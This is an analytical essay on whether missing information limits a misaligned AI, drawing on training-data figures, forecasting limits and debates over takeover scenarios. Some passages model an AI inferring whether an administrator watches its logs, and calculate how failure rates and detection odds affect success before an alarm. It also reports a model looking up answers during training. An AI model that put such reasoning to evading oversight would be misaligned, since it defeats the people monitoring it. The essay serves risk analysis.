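# Does limited information bound what a misaligned AI could do? Data quality and the internet as a source of capability

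## How an AI system gets its information

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. People who study the risks from such systems disagree about what would limit the damage one could do. Some point mainly to how well the system reasons, while others point mainly to what it can find out, arguing that even a very clever system cannot plan around facts it cannot learn.

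If missing information limits what an AI can do, then controlling data is a safety measure. Developers could leave some subjects out of the training text, and companies could keep a model away from the internet or from their internal records. If a capable system can work out or collect what it lacks, these measures would make people feel safer than they are, and may draw effort away from work on the system's aims or on what people allow it to do. The answer may also vary by subject, since a gap that matters a great deal in laboratory work might hardly matter in software.

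Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from text to predict and write text. Developers now also connect these models to tools such as search engines. A model gets information from the text it is first trained on, from later training on examples and on tasks whose results are checked, from material that people or software give it while it works, and from the results of its own actions.

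### Four routes into a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through a huge body of text and learns to predict the next token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Nobody marks which facts are important. The model picks up grammar, geography and chemistry because they help it predict the next token.

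In 2026, this stage uses tens of trillions of tokens. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the model of the same name, describes training on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, then on 3.55 trillion more in a follow-up stage weighted towards science, mathematics and programming. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 20 trillion, as does JD.com's *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for a much smaller model. Thirty trillion tokens is about 22 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day roughly half a million years to read.

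These sizes come from developers that publish them, and the makers of the strongest models mostly do not. According to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, OpenAI did not disclose its training data and methods for GPT-5.6 and named only broad sources: the public web, licensed data, users and human trainers.

Pretraining text also goes out of date. In Microsoft AI's pretraining data, the public code ends in June 2025, the web pages in September 2025, and the books and journals in March 2026. Information about later events has to reach the model some other way.

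After pretraining, developers train the model on worked examples, each of which pairs a request with a good response or records a whole task. Another AI model often produces these examples. NVIDIA had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 carry out tasks on a computer's command line, and built a training set of about 370,000 of the resulting conversations. NVIDIA's main stage of training on examples used about 70 billion tokens, based on the sequence lengths and sample counts it lists, or about a third of one per cent of the number used in pretraining.

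The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an automatic check finds the result correct. The check might compare an answer with a known solution or run software against tests. Microsoft AI assembled more than 5 million problems in science, mathematics and engineering, 160,000 competitive-programming problems, 265,617 software-repair tasks and 130,000 tasks that involve using tools such as booking systems. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in more than 10,000 environments (simulated settings in which a model can act) across over 20 domains.

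Good checked tasks are much scarcer than text. Microsoft AI built its software-repair tasks from 102 million proposed code changes on the public site GitHub. Each change had to come with a description of the problem, in software that would still run, and with tests that failed before the repair and passed after it. About one in 380 changes met these requirements.

The training works by comparing a model's attempts at the same problem. Microsoft AI's model made up to 128 attempts at each problem, and the developers discarded problems it solved in fewer than 10% or more than 80% of attempts, because near-identical results leave little to learn from. A pass-or-fail check supplies at most one bit of information per attempt (the answer to a single yes-or-no question), even when the attempt runs to tens of thousands of words. This is a tiny amount compared with the pretraining text, but it is information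 that no document contains about which of this particular model's methods work.

Retrieval means putting outside material, such as search results, in front of a model while it works, without changing its training. The amount of material is limited by the context window, which is how much text the model can take into account at once. MAI-Thinking-1's window holds 256,000 tokens, and Nemotron 3 Ultra's holds a million, or about 750,000 words. By March 2026, the AI company Anthropic had made a million-token window generally available for two of its Claude models, according to the software developer Simon Willison. A million tokens is only one part in 20 million of Nemotron's pretraining text, but the retrieved material can be new, private or directly relevant to the task.

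A model can also search more than once. NVIDIA worked with outside suppliers on training tasks that take 50 to 100 searches each, and used another set of examples in which a model explores a store of 15 million web documents, opening pages and looking for particular passages. Over a long job, a model can therefore consult far more text than its window holds at once. But it may not make good use of the text in its window. On RULER, a test of how well models handle long inputs, NVIDIA's base model scored 95.3 at 64,000 tokens and 76.8 at a million.

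Finally, a model with access to tools can act and observe the result. For example, it can run a program, read the error message and try again. The result enters the context window as a search result would, but the information did not exist until the model acted. During training, developers can turn the outcome into a reward that is used to update the model's parameters. In ordinary use the parameters usually don't change, so the model retains what it learned only for the session unless someone (or the model itself) saves notes or feeds the record into later training.

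The information gained through this last route has no natural unit of size, since the amount depends on how long the model runs and what it can access. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a system that works on loosely defined engineering problems for days, tests its own work as it goes, and coordinates hundreds of subordinate AI agents, sometimes more than a thousand. A run like that can generate a great deal of new information about the software it works on, but very little about anything the system cannot access.

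### Information, knowledge, skill and capability

Information, knowledge, skill and capability are different things, though people often treat them as the same when arguing about AI and data. Surgery illustrates the differences. A surgical manual contains information. A student who has studied the manual and can answer questions about it has knowledge. Finding the source of a bleed in a living patient and stopping it is a skill, which surgeons acquire over years of supervised operations. Capability is what someone can bring about in a given setting. A surgeon stranded on an island without instruments, blood or an anaesthetist still has the skill but has lost most of the capability.

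Language models show a similar gap between the information they are trained on and what they can use. NVIDIA took a partly trained smaller model and trained it on a further 100 billion tokens, which included questions that another AI model had written from Wikipedia articles. The model's score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 40.2 to 50.2. NVIDIA's training mixtures already include Wikipedia, so much of the gain probably came from making facts the model had already seen easier to recall.

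Developers use checked tasks to turn a model's knowledge into skill. Microsoft AI says pretraining and the stage after it gave its model broad knowledge but didn't teach it to carry out long tasks, which it learned through practice. Including science and mathematics problems in the training also improved the model's software repair and tool use, but practice on software and tools neither helped nor harmed its science.

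Information can also replace skill. Microsoft AI drew its repair tasks from public projects, so the correct repair was often available online or in the project's stored history, and the model sometimes searched for it. For someone worried about what an AI can do, a repair it looks up matters as much as one it works out itself. Microsoft AI considered these lookups cheating, so its engineers restricted internet access and deleted the later history.

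This is a small, practical example of control over information. With the answers closed off, the model still learned to repair software by practising against tests, and the finished model solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding test of software engineering. The conditions were favourable, because the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of code and had a fast, reliable check on every attempt, which many activities outside software lack.

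### Data quantity, quality and coverage

The claim that an AI "lacks data" can refer to several different shortages. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives a breakdown that it credits to Herbie Bradley.

Data quantity is how much data there is of a kind the model already has. More encyclopaedia articles would increase it, as would more programming tasks of the same difficulty. Microsoft AI removes duplicates and near-duplicates from its text because a model gains little from further training on material it has exhausted. A raw token count includes any repeated text, so it can overstate how much a model can learn from the data.

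Data quality is how well the data demonstrates the skill that developers want an AI system to learn. An expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem is higher-quality data than a muddled attempt at it. Developers can raise average quality by commissioning better examples or throwing out bad ones.

Data coverage is whether the data shows a given piece of knowledge or skill at all. Forethought's examples include operating factory machines and building financial models in spreadsheets. An AI's training data may include many finished financial models but no step-by-step record of anyone building one. Adding ten thousand more finished spreadsheets would increase the quantity of data, and polishing them would increase the quality, but the data still wouldn't show the process of building one.

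How much any of these shortages matters depends on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill level. Current models need far more data than people do to learn something new. Forethought expects this weakness to slow AI progress but not stop it.

Coverage is probably the most important of the three for determining what a misaligned AI could do. Tens of trillions of tokens contain a great deal about most subjects people write about. Coverage is doubtful for things people seldom write down, or write down only in places a model cannot access.

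### What a harmful plan might need to know

A large-scale harmful project by an AI system would probably draw on knowledge of software, people and organisations. Some projects would also require laboratory work, and nearly all would require the system to understand where it is running, what it can do there and who is watching. In each of these areas, some of the relevant knowledge is general and public, and some is specific to a time and place.

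| Subject | What public text tends to cover | What someone usually has to find out on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Programming languages, manuals, published code | How one organisation has set up its own machines |
| People | Psychology, history, public biographies | What a particular person believes, wants and will notice |
| Organisations | Laws, official procedures, company reports | Who really makes a decision, and which rules staff ignore |
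| Laboratory work | Textbooks and research papers | How materials and equipment behave in practice |
| The system's own situation | How developers generally train, test and monitor AI | Whether this is a test, and what oversight is in place |

Pretraining supplies most of the information in the middle column. It largely doesn't cover the right-hand column, so the system has to get that information through retrieval or action. The clearest example is the system's own situation. Developers collect the pretraining text before the finished model exists, so the text can describe earlier models and common oversight methods in detail, but not where the new model is running today.

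A gap in the right-hand column does not by itself stop a plan, because the system might guess, ask, or get help from a person who knows. Much then depends on the consequences of being wrong. A failed attempt at a programming task often takes seconds and produces an error message that shows what to fix. A failed laboratory procedure can take days and use up materials, and it may leave no clue about the cause. A wrong guess about a person or an organisation can alert the people who would intervene, which may rule out a second attempt.

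## The argument that information, not intelligence, sets the limit

People who expect missing information to hold back a misaligned AI rarely set out every step of their reasoning. The full argument needs four premises:

1. What an agent (anything that acts in pursuit of a goal) can bring about depends on how well it predicts the effects of its actions.
2. An agent's evidence limits how well it can predict, so past some point more thinking about the same evidence adds little.
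3. The information an AI would need to cause a catastrophe is missing from the data it can get, or that data is too poor to use.
4. The AI cannot obtain the information quickly and unnoticed.

If all four hold, limited information bounds the danger. But "bounds" could mean that missing information makes the harm impossible, delays it, or forces the AI to take visible steps that give people a chance to intervene. Suppose a plan depends on how some material behaves under conditions that nobody has measured. If nobody can make the measurement, the plan is impossible. If the measurement takes two years of experiments, the plan is delayed. If it takes a rented laboratory and three technicians, the plan may go quickly, but other people will see part of it.

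Limited information could make a harm impossible, delay it, or force the AI to take visible steps, and these conclusions need premises of different strengths. The harm is impossible only if the AI can never get the information. For a delay, the information only has to be slow to collect. The AI's steps are visible if collecting the information leaves traces, but this helps only if somebody is watching and able to act.

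### Thinking harder about the same evidence

A small calculation shows why more thinking can stop helping. Suppose an AI system is trying to work out whether an administrator reads its activity log every day, and starts at even odds. The administrator then responds to a logged error within a day. The system puts the chance of that at 90% for a daily reader and 30% for anyone else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

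$$P(H|D) = \frac{P(D|H)\,P(H)}{P(D)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

H is the hypothesis that the administrator reads the log daily, D is the data, and P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the data came in. A faster computer would reach 75% sooner, but no computer could get a better answer from these numbers. To become more certain, the system has to observe something else.

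Sebastian Benthall used this formula to reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a paper he posted online in 2017 with a 2015 copyright date. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had described an AI that repeatedly improves its own intelligence, using each gain to improve itself further, until its technological lead is large enough to dominate the world. Benthall provisionally accepts that a system whose intelligence grew exponentially would gain such a lead, but he disputes that the growth would happen.

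Bostrom's model of the growth is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. When a system works on itself, the effort rises with its intelligence. Benthall writes this as O = αI + β, with β standing for the work of outside researchers. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. But R may rise as well, since a system will probably find the easy improvements first. If R also rises in a straight line with I, the growth rate settles at a fixed value (the slope of O divided by the slope of R), and there is no explosion.

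The algebra is right, but linear growth isn't necessarily safe, because it can still pass the human level within a week if the rate is high enough. The result also depends on R rising at least in proportion to intelligence, I. If R rises only with the square root of I, for example, growth keeps accelerating, though it is slower than exponential.

Benthall therefore needs a reason to expect R to rise steeply, and he looks for one in prediction. Hacking and manipulation both depend partly on predicting what a computer or a person will do, so a system that cannot improve its predictions will struggle to improve at either. He lists four ways to predict better.

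| Way to predict better | What limits it, according to Benthall |
|---|---|
| Calculate the update more accurately | No calculation is more accurate than a perfect one |
| Calculate it faster | The speed of the hardware |
| Start from a better prior | The prior is whatever the system did not learn from data, so the system has no intelligent way of choosing a better one |
| Get better data | No fixed limit, but the system must interact with the world, so the difficulty depends on the world |

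A system that only rewrites its own software will therefore run out of improvements and need faster hardware and better data. Benthall adds that more data isn't always better, because a large but biased sample can make a perfectly calculated prediction worse. He concludes that if data and hardware limit the growth of intelligence, the regulators who control data storage and general-purpose computers may matter more than the researchers who design algorithms.

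Benthall rejects the takeover scenario outright in his abstract, but the rest of his paper supports a weaker conclusion. He twice says his argument is not decisive, and he lists the difficulty of getting data as unknown. At most, he shows that a system cannot keep improving forever without outside inputs. This suggests that a takeover would be delayed or would involve visible steps, since acquiring hardware and data usually involves other people. His policy proposal also depends on visibility, because regulators can control only the purchases and data collection they can detect.

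Benthall posted *Don't Fear the Reaper* to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and asked for criticism. One reader replied that he had shown only that a ceiling exists, and that most people in the debate already accepted that self-improvement must stop somewhere. The reader argued that what matters is how much room there is just above human intelligence, because a ceiling far beyond that protects nobody. Another reader agreed that Benthall had overreached but thought he was right that R cannot stay constant. This reader pointed out that mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both look exponential at first and both level off, but they differ in scale.

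The perfect calculation in Benthall's table is an upper limit that real computers can reach only in simple cases, because applying Bayes' rule exactly requires weighing every possible explanation of everything the system has observed. A third reader argued that intelligence consists largely of finding good approximations when data and memory are short. If reasoning were only the repeated use of Bayes' rule, people would differ only in processing speed and access to data. The same reader disputed the claim about priors, since a learner can pick up good starting assumptions from earlier experience. Pretraining on trillions of words seems to give language models such assumptions, which they then apply to each new problem.

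That reader agreed that strictly limiting an AI's data would probably slow an intelligence explosion. But the reader argued that an AI with internet access would have a "data overhang", far more information than it could process in a reasonable time. Each improvement in its processing would let it use more of that information. I find this more damaging to Benthall's case than the point about ceilings, because the reader accepts that data matters and still denies that it would run short.

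Anderson and Lawrence reach a similar limit by considering how predictable the world is rather than how capable the reasoner is. As Kaj Sotala summarises their argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), small errors in a forecast grow over time, and the number of possibilities to consider grows with them. Looking further ahead, as in weather forecasting, therefore takes exponentially more measurement and computation. In a passage that Sotala quotes in a 2016 draft of the paper, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence writes that beyond a certain horizon extra computing power doesn't help, "because uncertainty dominates". *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from AI Impacts, explains that such limits can be proved for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly. This supports the strongest conclusion, that some things are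 impossible, but only for plans that depend on long-range forecasts.

Sotala accepts that the limits are real but argues that there is no reason to think humans are close to them. The width of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs have held back human intelligence, and neither has anything to do with how predictable the world is. His best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Greece leaving the European Union by a given date. Each forecaster received a Brier score, where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. In the first year, the best forecasters, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, while the other participants scored 0.37. The superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

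Most superforecasters had no special expertise in the subjects of the questions, so better reasoning probably explains much of the gap. They reportedly beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified material by about 30%. Sotala cautions that this figure rests on a newspaper columnist's report of what one participant told him. Sotala also notes that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance three to five years ahead, so the contest doesn't show that good reasoning can predict the more distant future.

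In the 2016 draft, Sotala made the bolder claim that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do in practice. Sotala left this out of the later abstract, claiming only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. The evidence fits the later wording better, since the contest shows that ordinary forecasters fall short of the limits of prediction but not how far those limits extend. Eliezer Yudkowsky has gone much further, suggesting that a superintelligence might consider general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three video frames of a falling apple.

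### Knowledge that nobody has published

In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee writes that he doesn't expect any single system to take over the world, even though he accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. His main reason is that even an excellent reasoner may lack particular facts.

Lee thinks chess has misled people. The best chess program he cites has a rating of 3,545, against 2,839 for the top human player, and more computing power keeps making such programs stronger. But in chess both players see the whole board and the rules never change. A general or a company founder has to act without knowing many of the relevant facts, and often discovers which assumptions were wrong only after acting.

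Lee illustrates the limit with a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after reading 20 textbooks. Another 180 textbooks would not give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because they mostly repeat what she already knows. For the same reason, he suspected in 2023 that AI systems would level off around human performance on many tasks.

This reasoning works only where a learner depends on what other people have written down. One of Lee's readers offered AlphaZero as a counterexample, since it learned chess by playing against itself and far surpassed human players. In mathematics and programming, a system can also check many of its own attempts quickly and reliably, so there is little reason for progress to stop at the human level. Lee's example of the student applies better to subjects where only experiments can settle a question.

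Lee cites Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in the search for a good light-bulb filament. He applies the lesson to Bostrom's scenario of an AI that designs microscopic machines and secretly manufactures them across the globe. If such machines are possible at all, Lee expects them to require years of trial and error and complex, expensive equipment. When Lee put this to him in an interview, Bostrom said that a more intelligent designer could search for a design that tolerates uncertainty. He compared it to Lego, whose bricks click into place without anyone measuring them.

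Bostrom's reply matters for the third premise because the information a plan needs depends on the plan, and a clever planner can choose one that needs less. But a design that needs less information may not exist for every goal, and Bostrom gave no example of one for the machines in question. The planner would also have to know a good deal about the materials already to be confident that a design would tolerate the remaining uncertainty.

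Lee also argues that much valuable knowledge exists but is private, held in people's heads and in company databases. He borrows the argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. Rocket companies know about rockets and chip companies know about chips, and expertise in one subject doesn't give a company the facts about another. Lee therefore expects many specialised AIs with different strengths. He adds that armies and weapons makers are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI.

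The comparison with Hayek is weaker than it looks, because a central planner has to make good decisions about a whole economy, whereas a harmful plan might need only a few pieces of private knowledge. Lee also expects rocket companies to build AIs that draw on their own expertise, which would put that private knowledge within reach of an AI system. Scattered knowledge would hinder a misaligned AI working from outside these companies more than one that many companies had installed and connected to their files.

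Lee says that none of these AIs will be able to take over the world, but his reasons mostly support weaker conclusions. Years of trial and error would delay a takeover. Needing human help would make an attempt visible if, as Lee expects, people refuse to help unless they understand what they are doing and why. That expectation may be too hopeful, because people routinely do small parts of a job without knowing its purpose. For example, a machine shop can make a component from a drawing without asking what it is for.

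### How fast the gaps could close

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats missing data as one limit among several and asks how long each would last. He borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input when the others stay fixed. For example, an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. He argues that people should likewise ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

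Amodei applies this to what he calls powerful AI: millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five things that could hold it back:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to happen in sequence
- a lack of data
- complexity, including chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead
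- constraints from humans, such as laws and people's reluctance to change their habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei's example of missing data is particle physics. Physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from particle accelerators to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

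Amodei's view rests on the idea that an intelligent agent can often work on obtaining whatever it lacks. He expects other inputs to hold intelligence back heavily at first, and expects intelligent systems to find ways round many of these limits over time, with physical laws as the main exception. He rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in days and the idea that shortages of real-world data would leave it with little to add.

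Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, says the main problem with biological data is quality, because measurements are noisy and rarely isolate the effect of interest. He argues, against sceptics who think AI can analyse this data but not improve it, that a capable system would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments, directing robots or people to run them, and inventing better ways to measure. He guesses that a much larger number of talented researchers could discover major new tools and techniques at least ten times as fast. One of his reasons is that scientists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR, a gene-editing method, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. More intelligence might have shortened that delay, but the example is weak evidence about discoveries that depend on data nobody has collected.

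Amodei argues that limited information would delay powerful AI, but that the delay shrinks as systems become more capable. He doesn't regard it as sufficient protection. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he uses the same definition of powerful AI for the level that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that such a system might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

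One of Amodei's five limits is also much weaker against a misaligned system. He says an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get its results, and that an unaligned one brings the discussion back to risk. A medical researcher has to wait for approval before testing a drug on patients. A system that ignored the rules would skip that wait, but it would still need patients and time for the drug to act, and people might notice what it was doing.

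### Getting results without accurate prediction

The first premise, that an agent's power depends on how well it predicts, looks the safest of the four, but an agent can sometimes manage with poor predictions. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested that a system asked for a plan would avoid plans that rely on predicting unpredictable things. Sotala considers a single master plan that covers every possibility "surely impossible", but points out that expert game players don't work out a whole winning game before the first move. They adapt to each position better than a novice would.

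Making many cheap attempts requires even less foresight. A fraudster who sends the same message to thousands of people doesn't need to know who will believe it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give more than 99%. The sender would be wrong about almost every recipient and would still very probably get a reply. Lee uses Edison's filaments to show that invention takes more than cleverness, which is true, but Edison also reached his goal without being able to predict which material would work.

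The first premise should therefore say that what an agent can bring about depends on how well it predicts or on how many failures it can tolerate. The agent still needs some ability to predict, because it has to choose a kind of attempt that could work and recognise success. Each failure can also provide evidence for the next attempt, so an agent that starts out ignorant may become better informed.

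Cheap attempts are common in software but much rarer in laboratory work. When people are watching, the cost of a failure includes the risk of discovery. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting someone who puts a stop to the whole effort. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

If each attempt has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of success and each failure has a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the agent has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the alarm is raised, however many attempts it is prepared to make. If each failure has a one-in-10,000 chance of raising the alarm, its chance of success is about 91%. The agent predicts equally badly in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often people notice its failures.

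## How much can be inferred from very little evidence

The second premise of the argument is that past some point, thinking more about the same evidence adds little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the forum LessWrong, thinks this point comes much later than most people assume, and made the case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008).

### A message from the stars

In the story, stars across the sky start to change brightness, one every second. Each gets either brighter or dimmer by the same factor, so people on Earth read the changes as a string of bits. The changes stop after about seven weeks, and people arrange the resulting 4,194,304 bits into a grid. The average IQ in this world is 140, and its scientists spend the next ten years studying the grid. They rule out all but two theories, one that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other that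 it is the output of a simple computation.

A second grid rules out the computation theory. The third arrives a decade later and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected. The grids are frames of a video from slow and rather dim aliens. By the time the aliens try to teach humanity their word for "rock", humanity has worked out much of the aliens' physics and is planning how to talk its way out of the computer simulation it lives in.

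Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using all the information in his evidence. He adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. He means that the system would be considering relativity by then, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He points out that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it, so a good reasoner can have the right theory ready before seeing evidence that requires it.

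People have tried puzzles like the one in the story. In 2022 a LessWrong member posted a file of unexplained data and gave readers two weeks to work out what had produced it. They solved it in two days, though the file used a standard number format and contained the complete output of a short program. In 2023 a spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message designed by an artist. More than 4,000 people tried to decode it, according to IFLScience's *Alien Signal From Mars Finally Decoded One Year On*, and decoding it took just over a year. ESA's *To Mars and back* reports that a father and daughter recognised a simple picture of five amino acids. The solvers of both puzzles already knew a great deal about computers or chemistry, so neither result is good evidence about a mind that starts out knowing almost nothing.

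### Counting the evidence in bits

Each bit of evidence can, at best, halve the possibilities. Picking one out of a billion equally likely hypotheses therefore takes about 30 bits, since 2 multiplied by itself 30 times is just over a billion. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, holds

$$640 \times 480 \times 24 = 7{,}372{,}800 \text{ bits}$$

On this count, a single frame has enough bits to pick out one hypothesis in a billion almost 250,000 times over.

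The count is only an upper limit, though. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so many of the bits are redundant, and most of the rest concern things like the apple's colour and the lighting. Yudkowsky accepts that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) proves a version of this for forecasting. No method, however elaborate, can improve on a forecast that ignores the evidence by more than the mutual information between the evidence and the outcome, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

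So how many of the frame's 7.4 million bits help to decide between Newton and Einstein? At the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory have a relative size of roughly

$$\frac{GM}{rc^2} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. That is less than one part in a billion. A pixel is one part in 480 of the frame's height, which is about three million times too coarse. By comparing shades all along the apple's edge, a system might locate the apple to a thousandth of a pixel, but this would still be 3,000 times too coarse. Even a perfect camera might not help, because the correction would look like slightly stronger or weaker gravity, and the system has no way of knowing how strong gravity should be.

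Three frames don't even determine the apple's acceleration precisely. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and its view is one metre tall. The apple then falls about five pixels further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. An error of half a pixel in the middle position would change the estimated acceleration by almost a fifth. Some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly, so the system would need a fourth frame to check that the acceleration was constant.

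Bayes' rule shows what follows for the two theories. Written as odds, with E for Einstein's theory, N for Newton's and D for the frames, it is

$$\frac{P(E|D)}{P(N|D)} = \frac{P(D|E)}{P(D|N)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(N)}$$

Both theories predict the same pixels, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the frames don't change the odds between them. The frames can still make both theories more likely by ruling out worlds without solid objects or acceleration.

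The ranking of hypotheses therefore depends entirely on the prior, the weight each one has before any evidence. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. If Einstein's theory took 20 more bits to state than Newton's, it would start about a million times less likely. With 100 more bits, the factor would be about 10<sup>30</sup>. A system might well keep considering a hypothesis with million-to-one odds against it, but it would be unwise to base a plan on it.

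### A physicist's objections

The most detailed reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In it, titotal interprets Yudkowsky as claiming that the system would give relativity a fairly high probability, which is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. The main objection is that observations have to suit the question, and scientists usually have to arrange this deliberately. This objection also counts against the weaker claim.

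titotal agrees that the first few frames would teach the system an enormous amount. Two pictures of a turning apple might reveal solid objects in three dimensions, and a third could show that objects speed up. After that the returns fall quickly, as they do in Yudkowsky's own story, and the twenty-first frame adds very little to the first twenty. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a toy one if the lens cap is on.

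In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side in a video don't visibly move closer together because their mutual attraction is far too weak. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each accelerate at about 2.7 × 10<sup>-11</sup> metres per second squared (titotal's figure is about ten times too small) and move roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

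To explain the fall by mutual attraction, the system would also have to suppose that an object about 10<sup>25</sup> times heavier than the apple lies out of view. Simpler explanations are that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein built general relativity on the idea that a passenger could not distinguish such acceleration from gravity. But Einstein also had evidence that no webcam would capture. Each century, Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds, or about a hundredth of a degree, more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38 arcseconds).

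titotal then reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory of gravity. A system that confidently deduced relativity from them would be wrong about the world that produced them. One reader replied that the system could still reason about what kind of universe contains people who make such pictures. That might favour richer laws of physics, but it is a long way from the pixels.

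Other readers defended inference from a single image in more detail. One argued that titotal had no good reason to treat Newton's theory as the default. Relativity takes far more code to simulate, but its basic equations are short, and a mind used to curved geometry might find the two theories about equally simple. titotal conceded that relativity could be the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for a system with three frames. The reader had deliberately avoided defending the three-frame claim.

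Some readers thought the light in the picture was a more promising route to relativity than the fall. Shadows, water droplets and the coloured fringes that a lens produces all depend on how light behaves, and Einstein came to relativity partly through the laws of light. But a webcam records only three colour values for each pixel, which titotal considers far too few to reconstruct a spectrum.

Another reader guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes. But a full hypothesis also needs what someone else in the discussion called "bridge rules", which connect the laws to what the system sees. These include the facts that there is a camera, that it is on a planet, and that the planet has apples. An ideal reasoner might prefer more complicated laws if they came with shorter bridge rules. The reader who made the kilobyte guess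 thought a megabyte might cover both the laws and the bridge rules, but nobody in the discussion worked it out.

titotal has the better of the argument about gravity, since none of the replies identifies anything in the frames that would look different under Einstein's theory. This does less to limit a capable AI than it might seem to. titotal expects an AI could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did, given the results of the same experiments.

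### Chaos and the forecast horizon

The webcam fails because it is too coarse, so a better instrument would help. In a chaotic system, even a vastly better instrument helps only a little. Suppose a measurement starts with an error δ, the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches ε, and errors double every T days. The forecast then lasts for

$$\tau = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\right)$$

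*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives an equivalent formula. If errors double every two days, measurements that are a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(1,000), or about 20 days. Another 20 days would require a further thousandfold improvement. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* treats this as a limit on how far any intelligence can forecast, because more thinking cannot remove the original measurement error.

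Two days is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time in weather. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found shorter doubling times of about 33 to 37 hours in AI weather models, which would reduce the gain to about two weeks.

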